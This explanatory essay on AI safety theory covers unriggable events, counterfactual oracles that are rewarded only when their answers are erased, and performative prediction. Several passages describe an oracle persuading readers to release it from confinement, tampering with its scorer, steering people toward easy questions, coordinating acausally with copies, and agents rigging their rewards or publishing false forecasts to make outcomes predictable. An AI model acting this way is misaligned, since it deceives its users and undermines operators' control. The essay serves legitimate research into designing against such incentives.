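All of this depends on P(E | a) being the same for every act. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event with this property unriggable, and they define it for agents that act many times. They represent an event X by an indicator, which assigns to each complete history a number from 0 to 1, the probability that X happened in that history. Given the history so far, h, and a policy π for the future, the indicator has an expected value, I_X^π(h). The event is unriggable if, for every history h and any two policies π and π′,

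I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h).

The agent's estimate of an unriggable event's probability can still change as evidence comes in, but the agent can't choose a policy that will raise or lower the estimate on average. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) extend the definition to agents that learn what to value while they act. They point out that an unriggable estimate forms a martingale, so its expected value after the next step equals its current value, whatever the agent does.

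Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the opposite case with a robot at a concert venue. Half of the people arriving are adults, and the robot's impression of whether someone is an adult is right two times in three. The robot can give the person a wristband that permits drinking, refuse one, or ask for ID and lose 1. There is a 1% chance that a human then checks the person's age, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

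If only its work at the door counted, the robot would give wristbands to people who look adult. Once the bar counts too, that policy earns an average reward of 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.50 per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. Its reward at the bar depends on an event it controls at the door. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a simpler example, a bot that earns its reward by admitting users who enter the right password. If the bot can talk to the users, its best policy is to tell them the password.

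Rigging can even lead an agent to do worse by every standard it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will adopt whichever career goal a parent names. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child asks the mother and gets 9, because asking the father would yield only 1. Yet by either career goal, the child would have scored one point more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes such a sacrifice if the learning process is unriggable.

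### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for behaving as if some event could never happen. Here the agent effectively disbelieves in "not E". According to their Theorem 13, if E is unriggable, an agent with accurate beliefs that receives a reward R if E occurs and a constant c otherwise will behave in the same way as an agent that is certain of E and maximises R.

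The proof starts with any history h and the policies the agent could follow from there. For each policy π, S(π) is the sum of the rewards in the possible futures where E occurs, each multiplied by that future's probability.

The agent that is certain of E ignores every future without E and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to one. It does this by dividing by the probability of E, so it values the policy at

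V_E(π) = S(π) / P(E | h).

The divisor would normally depend on π, but E is unriggable, so it is the same for every policy.

The agent with accurate beliefs receives c in the futures without E and R in the others. It values the policy at

V(π) = c × P(not E | h) + S(π) = c × P(not E | h) + P(E | h) × V_E(π).

The policy affects only V_E(π). The rest of the formula multiplies this value by a fixed positive number and adds a fixed amount. Neither step changes which policy scores highest, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which city is hottest.

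This is also why the size of c makes no difference. Suppose E has a probability of 1% and two acts score 0.8 and 0.9 if it occurs. Their expected rewards are 0.008 and 0.009 when c = 0, and 4.958 and 4.959 when c = 5. The gap is 0.001 in both cases.

That gap is small, so the reward outside E must be exactly constant. A gain of even 0.0011 outside E would outweigh an advantage of 0.1 within it. The proof also requires P(E | h) to be above zero. If the agent learns that E has not occurred, every policy yields c from then on, and we can no longer use the theorem to predict what the agent will do.

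If the agent can influence E, the constant c affects whether it tries to. Suppose the agent can raise the probability of E from 1% to 2%, and will score 0.8 within E either way. With c = 0, doing so raises its expected score from 0.008 to 0.016, so it does. With c = 1, doing so lowers its expected score from 0.998 to 0.996, so it doesn't. Our forecaster's squared-error score is never above zero, so if it got zero outside E, it would prefer E not to happen. *Utility vs Probability* considers choosing a constant that makes the agent value E happening and E not happening equally, but this requires access to the agent's probability estimates. The agent may also stop valuing them equally if it learns something new before E is decided.

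### Keeping the unwanted consequence out of the event

Paying the forecaster only when an unriggable event occurs is not enough to make it ignore panics. Suppose the employer publishes the forecast every morning, tosses a coin every evening and pays the forecaster only on heads. The forecaster can't affect the coin, but depositors have read the forecast whichever way it lands. On days when it lands heads, the expected errors are therefore still 0.16 for a report of 20% and 0.07 for a report of 92%. The payment rule halves the expected loss from each report, so the forecaster still reports 92%.

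The employer needs E to be an event in which nobody reads the forecast. In general, the agent's act must not change the probability of E, and the unwanted consequence must not affect the reward when E occurs. The coin meets only the first requirement.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot meets both if the venue rewards it only when a human checks the person's age. The chance of a check is 1% whatever the robot does. If the human checks, they take away any wristband a teenager shouldn't have, so handing out extra wristbands brings in no extra drink sales. The robot serves whoever still has a wristband, and doing so is worth 1/2 on average under every policy below.

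| Policy at the door | Average reward if a human checks | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for people who look adult | 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 | 0.0017 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 0 |
| Ask everyone for ID | 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 | −0.005 |

The robot now gives wristbands only to people who look adult, although it knows that a human will check just one person in a hundred.

### When the act is evidence about the event

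Theorem 13 resembles an older idea, the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) traces its history from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in 1954 with a story about a businessman. The man would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. An agent rewarded only when E occurs can reason similarly. If it knew that E would not occur, it wouldn't care what it did, and if it knew that E would occur, it would want the act with the highest r(a). So it should choose that act even if it doesn't know whether E will occur.

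Richard Jeffrey pointed out that the principle fails if the act affects the event. In his version the election is for mayor, and buying the property helps the Democrat, who would be a disaster for the city. Suppose the property is worth 1 to the businessman whoever wins, and a Democratic victory is worth −10 to him. Buying raises the chance of that victory from 50% to 70%. The expected value of buying is then 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6, and that of not buying is −0.5 × 10 = −5, even though buying would be better by 1 if he knew who would win.

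Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to events that are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too much, because only causal dependence is a problem. He argues that the condition should be P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), where f and g are the acts and B is the event. The two conditions can give different results if the act and the event have a common cause.

The same difference can disrupt the employer's design. Suppose a program answers questions on a computer that runs hot half the time, and a second program on the same computer decides when to score the answers. E is the event that the second program scores an answer. The answering program cannot detect the temperature, but heat affects both programs. When E occurs, the two possible answers, A and B, score 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, whatever the temperature.

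| | Chance that the program answers A | Chance of E | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 75% | 2.5% | 0.0200 | 0.0225 |
| Cool | 25% | 0.5% | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |

Before the program deliberates, A and B are equally likely. If it answers A, the computer is probably hot, so P(E | A) = 0.75 × 0.025 + 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.02. The same calculation gives P(E | B) = 0.01. A program that follows EDT therefore computes

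A: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016

B: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

and answers A. One that follows CDT cuts the arrow from heat to the answer, which leaves the chance of E at 0.015 for both:

A: 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012

B: 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135.

It answers B, as would a program that was certain of E. By answering A, the evidential program is only managing the news.

B is the better answer whether the computer is hot or cool, but A looks better when we average over the two temperatures using the probability of each given that answer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The tickle defence applies here too, because a program that could read the temperature would choose B in either case, even if it followed EDT.

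A weaker correlation than the one in this example can be enough. Conditioning favours A whenever P(E | A) is more than 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times P(E | B). If P(E | B) is 1%, a P(E | A) of 1.13% is enough. Rare events are especially vulnerable because a tiny absolute difference in their probability can be a large relative one.

This problem does not arise in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, where the agent observes everything that influences its actions, but a real program could be influenced by things it doesn't observe.

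Another kind of manipulation is possible even when the probabilities are equal, and it affects causal agents too. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The chance that the reward depends on White winning is 1/2 either way, so the arrangement is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

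Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose the employer seals all of the forecasts and lets the forecaster choose, the evening before, which of two rules decides whether its next forecast counts. Under one rule the forecast counts if there are extra customers at the counter, and under the other if a ten-sided die lands on ten. Both have a 10% chance. But an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.16 on mornings with extra customers and about 0.025 on a morning picked at random, so the forecaster chooses the die and improves its score without improving its forecasts. Pearl makes a related point about his own condition, which allows an act to change which individuals belong to each group as long as the group sizes stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues want a stronger property they call uninfluenceability, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that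 the agent can learn but not alter.

The safest choice of E is therefore the outcome of a random draw that the agent can't affect and that has no causes in common with the agent's act. P(E | a) and P(E | do(a)) then both equal P(E), so the designer doesn't need to know which decision theory the agent follows. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), an early paper on making AI systems indifferent to particular events, recommends a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. It does so partly because the probability then stays constant, and partly because an agent that can work out the result in advance may have to divide zero by zero. An ordinary pseudorandom number generator could cause the same problem if the agent could predict its output. Even a good draw doesn't keep the unwanted consequence out of E, as the coin toss at the bank showed.

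### Betting at any odds

An agent that acts as if E were certain will also bet as if E were certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of someone convinced that a coin will land tails, who will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if its reward on heads is fixed regardless of what it does. Suppose a bet adds one cent to the agent's reward on tails and would otherwise subtract a million dollars on heads. Because the reward on heads is fixed, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 cents and accepts it. If its employer has to cover the loss, the employer's expected loss is about $500,000.

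Rewarding an agent only when an event E occurs breaks the usual connection between betting and belief. In the standard argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person who believes something to a certain degree will accept bets on or against it at the corresponding odds. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses cases where this fails. In one, a political expert expects a candidate to win an election but considers his victory such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she received after it. Her bets would mislead anyone who used them to infer her expectations. Savage's theory calls an event "null" for someone who doesn't care which consequences follow if it occurs, and gives null events a probability of zero. An agent paid only if E occurs doesn't care what follows otherwise, so Savage's method would wrongly imply that the agent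 is certain of E.

The agent's forecasts can mislead in the same way. If the employer asks for the probability of E and scores the answer only when E occurs, the agent's best report is 100%, even if it knows the true figure is 1%. Its forecasts of anything correlated with E will also be inaccurate. At the concert, for example, the robot believes with a probability of about 67% that someone who looks adult and keeps their wristband is an adult. But if a human had checked and left the wristband in place, the person would certainly be an adult, so the robot serves them as if there were no doubt. Suppose the venue added a penalty of 100 for serving a teenager. A robot rewarded for every customer would stop serving people on a 67% chance. One rewarded only when a human checks would keep serving them, because it would never incur the penalty when a human has checked.

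An agent rewarded only when an event E occurs gives no weight to harm that happens if E does not occur, so it will accept any amount of such harm for the smallest gain if E does occur. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A forecaster that can only write down a number cannot bet on E, but one that can trade with its employer's money might stake all of it on E.

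## Forecasters rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle, designed by Armstrong and O'Rourke, rewards a forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. The coin toss at the bank failed because depositors had read the forecast whichever way the coin landed. In this design the random event hides the forecast itself, so its warning cannot cause a panic on the days when the forecaster is rewarded.

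Armstrong and O'Rourke had a greater danger than bank runs in mind. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from its confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that could gain from its readers in this way would give that answer. Its operators could remove the motive by always switching it off before anyone read the answer, but then it would have no reason to answer well either. Rare, random erasures supply that reason. A question goes through these steps:

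1. Someone asks for the value of F, a quantity that the world will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of an erasure is small, say 1%.
4. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores o, waits until a source named in advance gives the true value of F, and pays the oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. The episode then ends.
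5. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards.

In the last step, the reward must be fixed at zero before anyone reads the answer, because otherwise a persuasive answer might lead readers to give the oracle a higher reward. Once the reward is fixed, the oracle gains nothing by persuading readers, and if the answer is erased, nobody reads it. This assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer.

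### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Write E for the erasure event and E( ) for an expected value. The oracle's reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The random draw makes E unriggable, so the oracle ranks its answers as if an erasure were certain. Because S is a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best report is then E(F | E, o). But nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot change F, and

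E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

The oracle therefore does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer. Erasing the answer restores McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

At the bank, reports are erased on 1% of mornings, and the forecaster is rewarded only for those reports. The expected error is 0.16 for an unread report of 20% and 0.68 for an unread report of 92%. The expected rewards are therefore −0.0016 and −0.0068, so the forecaster reports 20%. A published report of 92% would have an error of 0.07, but this doesn't affect the choice because published reports always earn zero. On 99 mornings out of 100, the employer publishes the 20% and depositors ignore it.

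Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for suitable scoring rules. Take any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards, write g′(o) for its slope at o, and pay

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

If m is the expected value of F, the expected payment is the height at m of the line tangent to g at o. Because g curves upward, this line lies below g everywhere except at o, so the expected payment is g(m) when o = m and less otherwise. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error score plus F², a term that the oracle usually cannot influence.

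The extra term matters when the oracle also chooses which outcome to assign a probability to. Suppose the employer asks which of three things will happen to the bank this year, and how likely it is. If nobody reads the answer, the bank has a 50% chance of staying independent, a 30% chance of being taken over and a 20% chance of failing. With g(o) = o², the expected reward for an honest probability p is p², so the oracle does best by naming the likeliest outcome. Under the plain squared-error score, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for independence but −0.16 for failure, so the oracle would name failure and accurately give it a 20% chance. For questions of this type, Armstrong and O'Rourke require g to increase with o, and they use the score as the reward without subtracting F². They also allow several questions under a single erasure event, with a reward equal to the sum of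 the scores.

### The 26-company experiment

To show what the answers mean, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's input says only which company the question is about. It has one hidden layer of 128 units, and its output is a predicted profit. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

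0.7 × (26 − i) + 0.6 × forecast.

A company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when the network announces 6.

The network learned only from erasure events and got no feedback from the other episodes. Its mean squared error on erased answers fell to zero, while its error on the answers that people read did not. A short calculation gives the level at which the second error should settle. Write u for the unread profit, 26 − i. A fully trained network announces u, the actual profit is then 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u, and the forecast is too low by 0.3u. The squared error is 0.09u². If the questions cover all the companies equally often, the average of u² is (0² + 1² + … + 25²) / 26 = 5,525 / 26 = 212.5, so

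mean squared error = 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

This corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4 on profits that average 16.25. The network has learned its task perfectly, but it predicts a different quantity from the one most readers would have in mind. An investor who wants the actual profit has to multiply the forecast by 1.3, which requires knowing how the market reacts. A forecast that allowed for its own effect would be 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

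The experiment offers little evidence about whether erasures would restrain a capable system. The network saw only a company's number, so it could not plan to influence investors, and the experiment could not test whether the reward rule would discourage such plans.

### Erasure without a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the design needs a reward function at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a simple sequence predictor would do. Such a system reads a series of observations and predicts the next one. When an erasure happens, the predictor's record of events gains a special symbol, e. Its task on every occasion is to give the best prediction for a history that ends in e, even though most histories will not. For this to work, the next observation x must not depend on the prediction once e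 has appeared:

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

for every history h and any two predictions p and p′. Any leak of an erased prediction to the outside world would break this condition.

Armstrong adds that the operators can measure influence by asking for one prediction with the symbol e and another without it. The difference shows how far publication could move the outcome. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5. But the test can miss a danger. At the bank, a predictor that works without the symbol could give either 20% or 92%, since both come true when published. If it gave 20%, the two predictions would agree, and the employer would learn nothing about the panic that a warning could start.

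A third description comes from machine learning. Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that an erasure event is a training episode. The system learns from examples whose correct answers, called labels, come from a process its output cannot affect. It never stops learning, and a random draw picks which episodes it learns from. Christiano had earlier described much the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where the draw also takes place after the system has answered.

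This timing separates the design from ordinary training on a fixed set of old examples, which go out of date and which a system may learn to tell from the questions it meets in use. If the draw comes after the answer and the system cannot predict it, the system cannot tell training episodes from others when it answers, so it cannot reserve its good behaviour for training. This protection is statistical, so rare faults can take a long time to show up in training. With 1% erasures, a fault that appears on one question in 10,000 will turn up in a training episode about once in a million questions.

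### Questions that a machine can score

Since no person sees an erased answer, the question has to state exactly what the automatic system should measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scorer receives the result. If nobody runs the test after erasures, the answers that people do read will be worthless.

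Armstrong later ran a contest for good questions and reminded entrants that every question must include an automated way to check the answer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai won $350 for suggestions of this type. An employer might ask what report a team of analysts would write after a month on a given problem. If the oracle's answer is erased, the team spends a month on the problem and writes the report, and the system scores the oracle's version by how closely it matches the team's. At a 1% erasure rate, the team has to do this for about one question in a hundred.

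Erasures also withhold answers at random, even when someone urgently needs one, and they slow learning. At an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle has to answer about 50,000 questions to collect 500 scored answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes list expense and delay among the drawbacks of this kind of training.

A subtler limit is that the world after an erasure may differ from a world that never had an oracle. Suppose depositors expect a forecast every morning and take a missing one as a bad sign, so that the chance of a run on a morning without a forecast is 40%. E(F | E) is then 40%, and the forecaster will report 40% every day. The published figure would reflect the alarm that a missing forecast would cause. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the erased forecast with the output of a simpler system that gives a fixed set of probabilities, so that the oracle predicts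 what would happen if people read the substitute's answer. In the company experiment, a substitute that always announced 5 would lead the oracle to answer 4.2 + 3 = 7.2 for the company with an unread profit of 6. That answer describes a world closer to the real one, but someone other than the oracle has to choose the substitute.

### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is erased. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers, the employer wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is rewarded for answering E(F | E₁). If it expects the employer to turn to the second oracle after E₁, its answer has to include the effect of whatever the second oracle tells the public.

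Under the company experiment's formula, adding reserve oracles quickly spoils the design. A single reserve oracle answers 6, the profit if nobody reads a forecast, because it is rewarded only when both oracles' answers vanish. But when only the original oracle's answer vanishes, which is nearly always the case, people read the reserve oracle's 6 and the profit is 7.8. The original oracle should therefore answer about 7.8. With two oracles in reserve it should answer about 8.9, and with three about 9.5. Each addition brings the answer closer to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast, even though every oracle works as designed.

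Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do this in practice, perhaps by rewording the question, because operators will want all their questions answered. They also see a more general problem in the logical connections between answers, which can let people learn about a hidden answer by reading the answers to related questions.

One possible fix is to score an oracle only when every related answer is erased. If the draws are independent and each has a 1% chance of erasing an answer, two related answers are both erased for one question in 10,000, and three for one in a million, so the oracle would hardly ever learn anything. Its answers would also describe an unusual situation in which somebody has asked the same thing repeatedly without getting a reply. Using a single draw to decide whether to erase all the related answers would keep erasures as frequent as before, but one operator would have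 to control every oracle involved.

### Several oracles at once

Separate organisations are unlikely to share a random draw. A reader of Dai's post described what could happen if several independently trained oracles to predict, say, the stock market. Each oracle would learn only from episodes in which its own answer was hidden, but the public could still read the other oracles' answers in those episodes, so it would learn from outcomes those answers had influenced.

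Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own forecast but people do see the other one. In the company experiment, suppose that people react to whichever forecast is public, or to the average if both are. For the company with an unread profit of 6, each oracle's best answer is then about 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's answer. The two answers are stable only when both are roughly 10.5. On ordinary days people read both forecasts and the profit comes out at about 10.5, so the error on read answers, which should have settled near 19.1 with one oracle, almost vanishes, and an operator could easily mistake this for an improvement.

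In the bank example, two such forecasters have more than one stable outcome. If both report 20%, each is right when its own report disappears, and the same is true if both report 92%. If they currently report 20%, a forecaster that follows CDT treats the other's report as given and cannot gain by switching to 92% alone, so the bank is safe for now.

A forecaster that follows EDT may reason differently. If both forecasters run the same program on the same data, each treats its own report as evidence about the other's. If it reports 92%, the other probably has too, depositors will read that warning, and a run is 92% likely, which gives an expected error of 0.07. If it reports 20%, the other probably has too, and the expected error is 0.16. It therefore reports 92%, even though its own report affects nothing on the mornings when it is rewarded.

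The two programs need not be identical. Let c be the probability that the other forecaster gives the same report, and suppose that 20% and 92% are the only reports allowed. The expected errors after an erasure are

report 92%: 0.678 − 0.605c

report 20%: 0.592 − 0.432c.

They are equal when c = 0.5, so conditioning favours 92% whenever a match is more likely than not. Paying for good news improved nothing in the case of John's rigged light, but here each forecaster's published warning makes the other's task easier. Two evidential forecasters therefore both score better than two that report 20%, at the bank's expense.

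Rubi and Johannes call oracles that count such connections "acausal". They warn that an acausal oracle might reason the same way about its past and future copies, even if it cares only about the question in front of it. It could give an answer that looks worse with all other answers held fixed, because giving it is evidence that its copies also answer in ways that help one another.

Building the oracle to follow CDT removes this motive, but the danger remains. If a causal forecaster knows the other will report 92%, it also reports 92%, because that is the accurate figure for the mornings when its own report disappears.

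Rubi and Johannes think the only complete protection is an oracle that predicts a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. If the oracle imagined only its own absence, people in the imagined world would still want an answer and would build another oracle, which would have to imagine its own absence in turn. But nobody knows how to train a system on a world without any oracles, because no random draw can move a question into such a world. The predictions might also be of limited use, because that world would be so unlike ours.

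A reader of their post proposed an alternative scenario in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, as if by a law of nature. This scenario is closer to the real world and gives nobody a reason to build a second oracle. A single erasure event covering every oracle would provide training data for this scenario, if all the operators could agree on one.

### What the training leaves open

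Training underspecifies a system when several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers elsewhere. Rubi and Johannes mainly discuss an oracle trained on historical records. Its predictions had no effect on the recorded events, so the data cannot show what it should do when its predictions have effects. The table applies their point to the company with an unread profit of 6.

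| What the network might learn to predict | Answer on past data | Answer in use | Squared error if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profit if nobody reads a forecast | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The profit if people read another system's forecast of 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| The profit if people read its own forecast | 6 | 10.5 | 20.25 |

In the past nobody published a forecast, so all of these rules give 6 and fit the record perfectly. Randomly erasing some answers while the network is in use can distinguish the rules. The network has to answer before the draw, when people will probably read its answer. If the draw erases the answer, the scorer compares it with what happened when nobody read it. This is a good reason to put up with erasures, but they leave several questions about the system open.

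An ignorant forecaster, which believes that nobody reads its answers, and an indifferent one, which knows that people may read them, both score perfectly on erased answers. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the ignorant one, because a system that does not know it has any influence cannot plan to use it, but they concede that it would be much harder to build. Its designers would have to find and remove the network's knowledge of itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the network never inferred that it existed, and either method might make it a worse forecaster. One reader replied that designs which impair a system's understanding are bound to break, and that an unusual objective is safer than an unusual way of thinking.

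An oracle that knows the unread world is not the real one could still choose its answer for its effects in the real world. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person whose friends ask whether Superman would beat Harry Potter. The person knows the question is about fiction but may choose the answer that will impress the friends. They therefore hold that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it also ignores the actual effects of its answers.

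The oracle's planning horizon also matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat every question as a separate episode and assume that the oracle maximizes only its reward in the current episode. An oracle that maximized its total score over many questions would have an incentive to influence its readers, because they choose its later questions. Rubi and Johannes note that such an oracle could try to steer people towards easy questions or, if it were minimizing total error, towards asking fewer questions. They call an oracle that considers each prediction in isolation "myopic". They think it plausible that training produces myopic oracles by default, but say that current methods can neither guarantee this nor test for it.

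The discussion under Dai's post describes a training method that would instead produce far-sighted networks. After each episode, the method keeps the network unchanged if it succeeded and scrambles it completely if it failed. Each decision depends only on the latest episode, but the networks that last are the ones that keep succeeding, including any that use one episode to make later ones easier. Christiano replied that such a method in effect optimises performance across episodes, whereas most commonly used algorithms roughly optimise each episode separately. Another participant thought that training might still produce far-sighted networks if these happened to be simpler or easier to find.

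### Objections to the scoring system

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical device in the same world as the oracle. The oracle's reward is whatever the device records, even if its designers meant it to compare the answer with the truth, and a capable enough oracle might find a way to influence it. Protecting the scorer from tampering is then the same kind of task as keeping the oracle confined, and the operators are still running a system that searches for ways around their precautions.

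Dai answered that the risk seemed much smaller if the answer stayed in protected storage until a simple formula compared it with an independently produced label. Christiano argued that the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error, would not push it towards tampering. He saw the question as one of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its training measured. A network that tries to be close to the true label and one that tries to get a good score behave identically in every episode without tampering, so they can't be distinguished by their scores.

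As the exchange went on, Dai became less confident. Even a network whose goal was to match the true label could do so by changing the label, if it found a way to affect the outside world after an erasure. The operators need a network that reduces its error while acting as if it had no influence on the label, whether or not it has any. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would easily produce it. The erasure rule makes such behaviour the best policy only as long as erased answers really have no effects.

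Dai also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to describe their designs as "both safe and useful". Some of the problems he listed would remain even if the random draw and the storage worked perfectly. For example, the oracle might expect a hostile government or another AI system to take over the scorer before the answer to its question is known. Its best answer if an erasure occurs would then be the one that the new controller will reward. The oracle has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will occur, so its users will read the same answer on the 99 occasions out of 100 when there is no erasure.

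## Forecasters whose answers are read

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answers, so its readers have to correct the forecasts for their own reactions. An employer can instead ask for forecasts that include those reactions, but then has to deal with the incentives that erasing the answers had removed.

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term into machine learning in 2020, and Oesterheld and colleagues adapted their framework to probability forecasts. If o is the published probability, then f(o) is the chance of the event once people have read o, so f includes the effect of everything readers do in response. A fixed point is a report for which f(o) = o. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. If changing the report always moves the true chance by less than the report changed, f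 has exactly one.

For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, the only fixed point is the earlier figure of 10.5. Nothing in the example is random, so 10.5 is also the only forecast with no error, and a forecaster that maximizes its score will give it.

With uncertain events, the score also depends on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose depositors' reactions would make either of two reported chances of a run accurate, 50% or 95%. An accurate report of o has an expected squared error of o(1 − o), which is 0.25 for the first report and 0.0475 for the second. The employer asked only for accuracy, but the scoring rule has given the forecaster a preference about the world, because the forecaster scores much better if a run is almost certain. The rule rewards probabilities far from 50%, whatever the event, so it would favour saving the bank if 95% were instead the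 chance that the bank survives.

### Why the best score is rarely at a fixed point

The forecaster doesn't have to choose among accurate reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a report of o is

f(o) = o − 1.5 × (o − 0.1)(o − 0.6)(o − 0.9),

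which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The squared error is (1 − o)² if a run happens and o² if it doesn't. Averaging the two gives

expected error = o² + (1 − 2o) × f(o).

| Published figure | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between others, like 60% here, never scores best under a strictly proper rule. The other two fixed points tie, but the forecaster can beat both by announcing that a run is certain. This is false, but the extra alarm raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, and the forecaster gains more from the added predictability than it loses by being 5.4 points off.

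A little calculus shows how general this is. As the report rises, the expected score (minus the expected error) changes at the rate

2(f(o) − o) − f′(o) × (1 − 2o),

where f′(o) is the rate at which the true chance responds to the report. The part 2(f(o) − o) rewards accuracy, since it is positive when the report is too low and negative when it is too high. The part containing f′(o) rewards influence. At a fixed point the accuracy part is zero, but the influence part usually isn't. It vanishes only if the report is 50% or if readers don't respond to small changes in it. At any other fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, the forecaster can improve its score by shading the figure slightly in one direction.

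Even weak influence has this effect. Suppose the chance of a run is 22.5% plus a quarter of the published figure. The only fixed point is 30%, with an expected error of 0.21. The best report is 20%, which makes the chance of a run 27.5% and lowers the expected error to 0.205. The gain is very small, but a forecaster that maximises its score will still publish a figure 7.5 points too low.

Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper rule, the probability that a fixed point between the extremes has the best score is zero if the readers' response is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions. They also measured the errors in a simulation with five possible outcomes and 1,000 random linear responses, 948 of which produced a result in time. Under the squared-error rule, the distance between the best-scoring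 report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. Because the responses were artificial, this figure shows only that the errors need not be small.

For events with two outcomes, they can construct a rule that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as the employer likes, if the employer knows a limit on how strongly readers respond. When the true chance can move by as much as the report does and the employer tolerates an error of one percentage point, the rule in their proof makes accuracy about 4,000 times as important near 67% as near 50%. They prove that every rule with this guarantee is similarly uneven. A system trained with such a rule might learn little about events with even odds, and it would still prefer some fixed points to others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of response. *Scoring Rules for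 Performative Binary Prediction* offers a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation, but its model has only two outcomes and relies on audits.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

The forecaster in these examples compares the scores that different reports would lead to, taking into account each report's effect on readers. Many training methods don't make this comparison. Suppose the operators of the company network publish its forecast, wait for the actual profit, train the network to predict that profit, and repeat. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5. Each round of training uses the latest profit as a fixed target, although the previous forecast helped to produce it.

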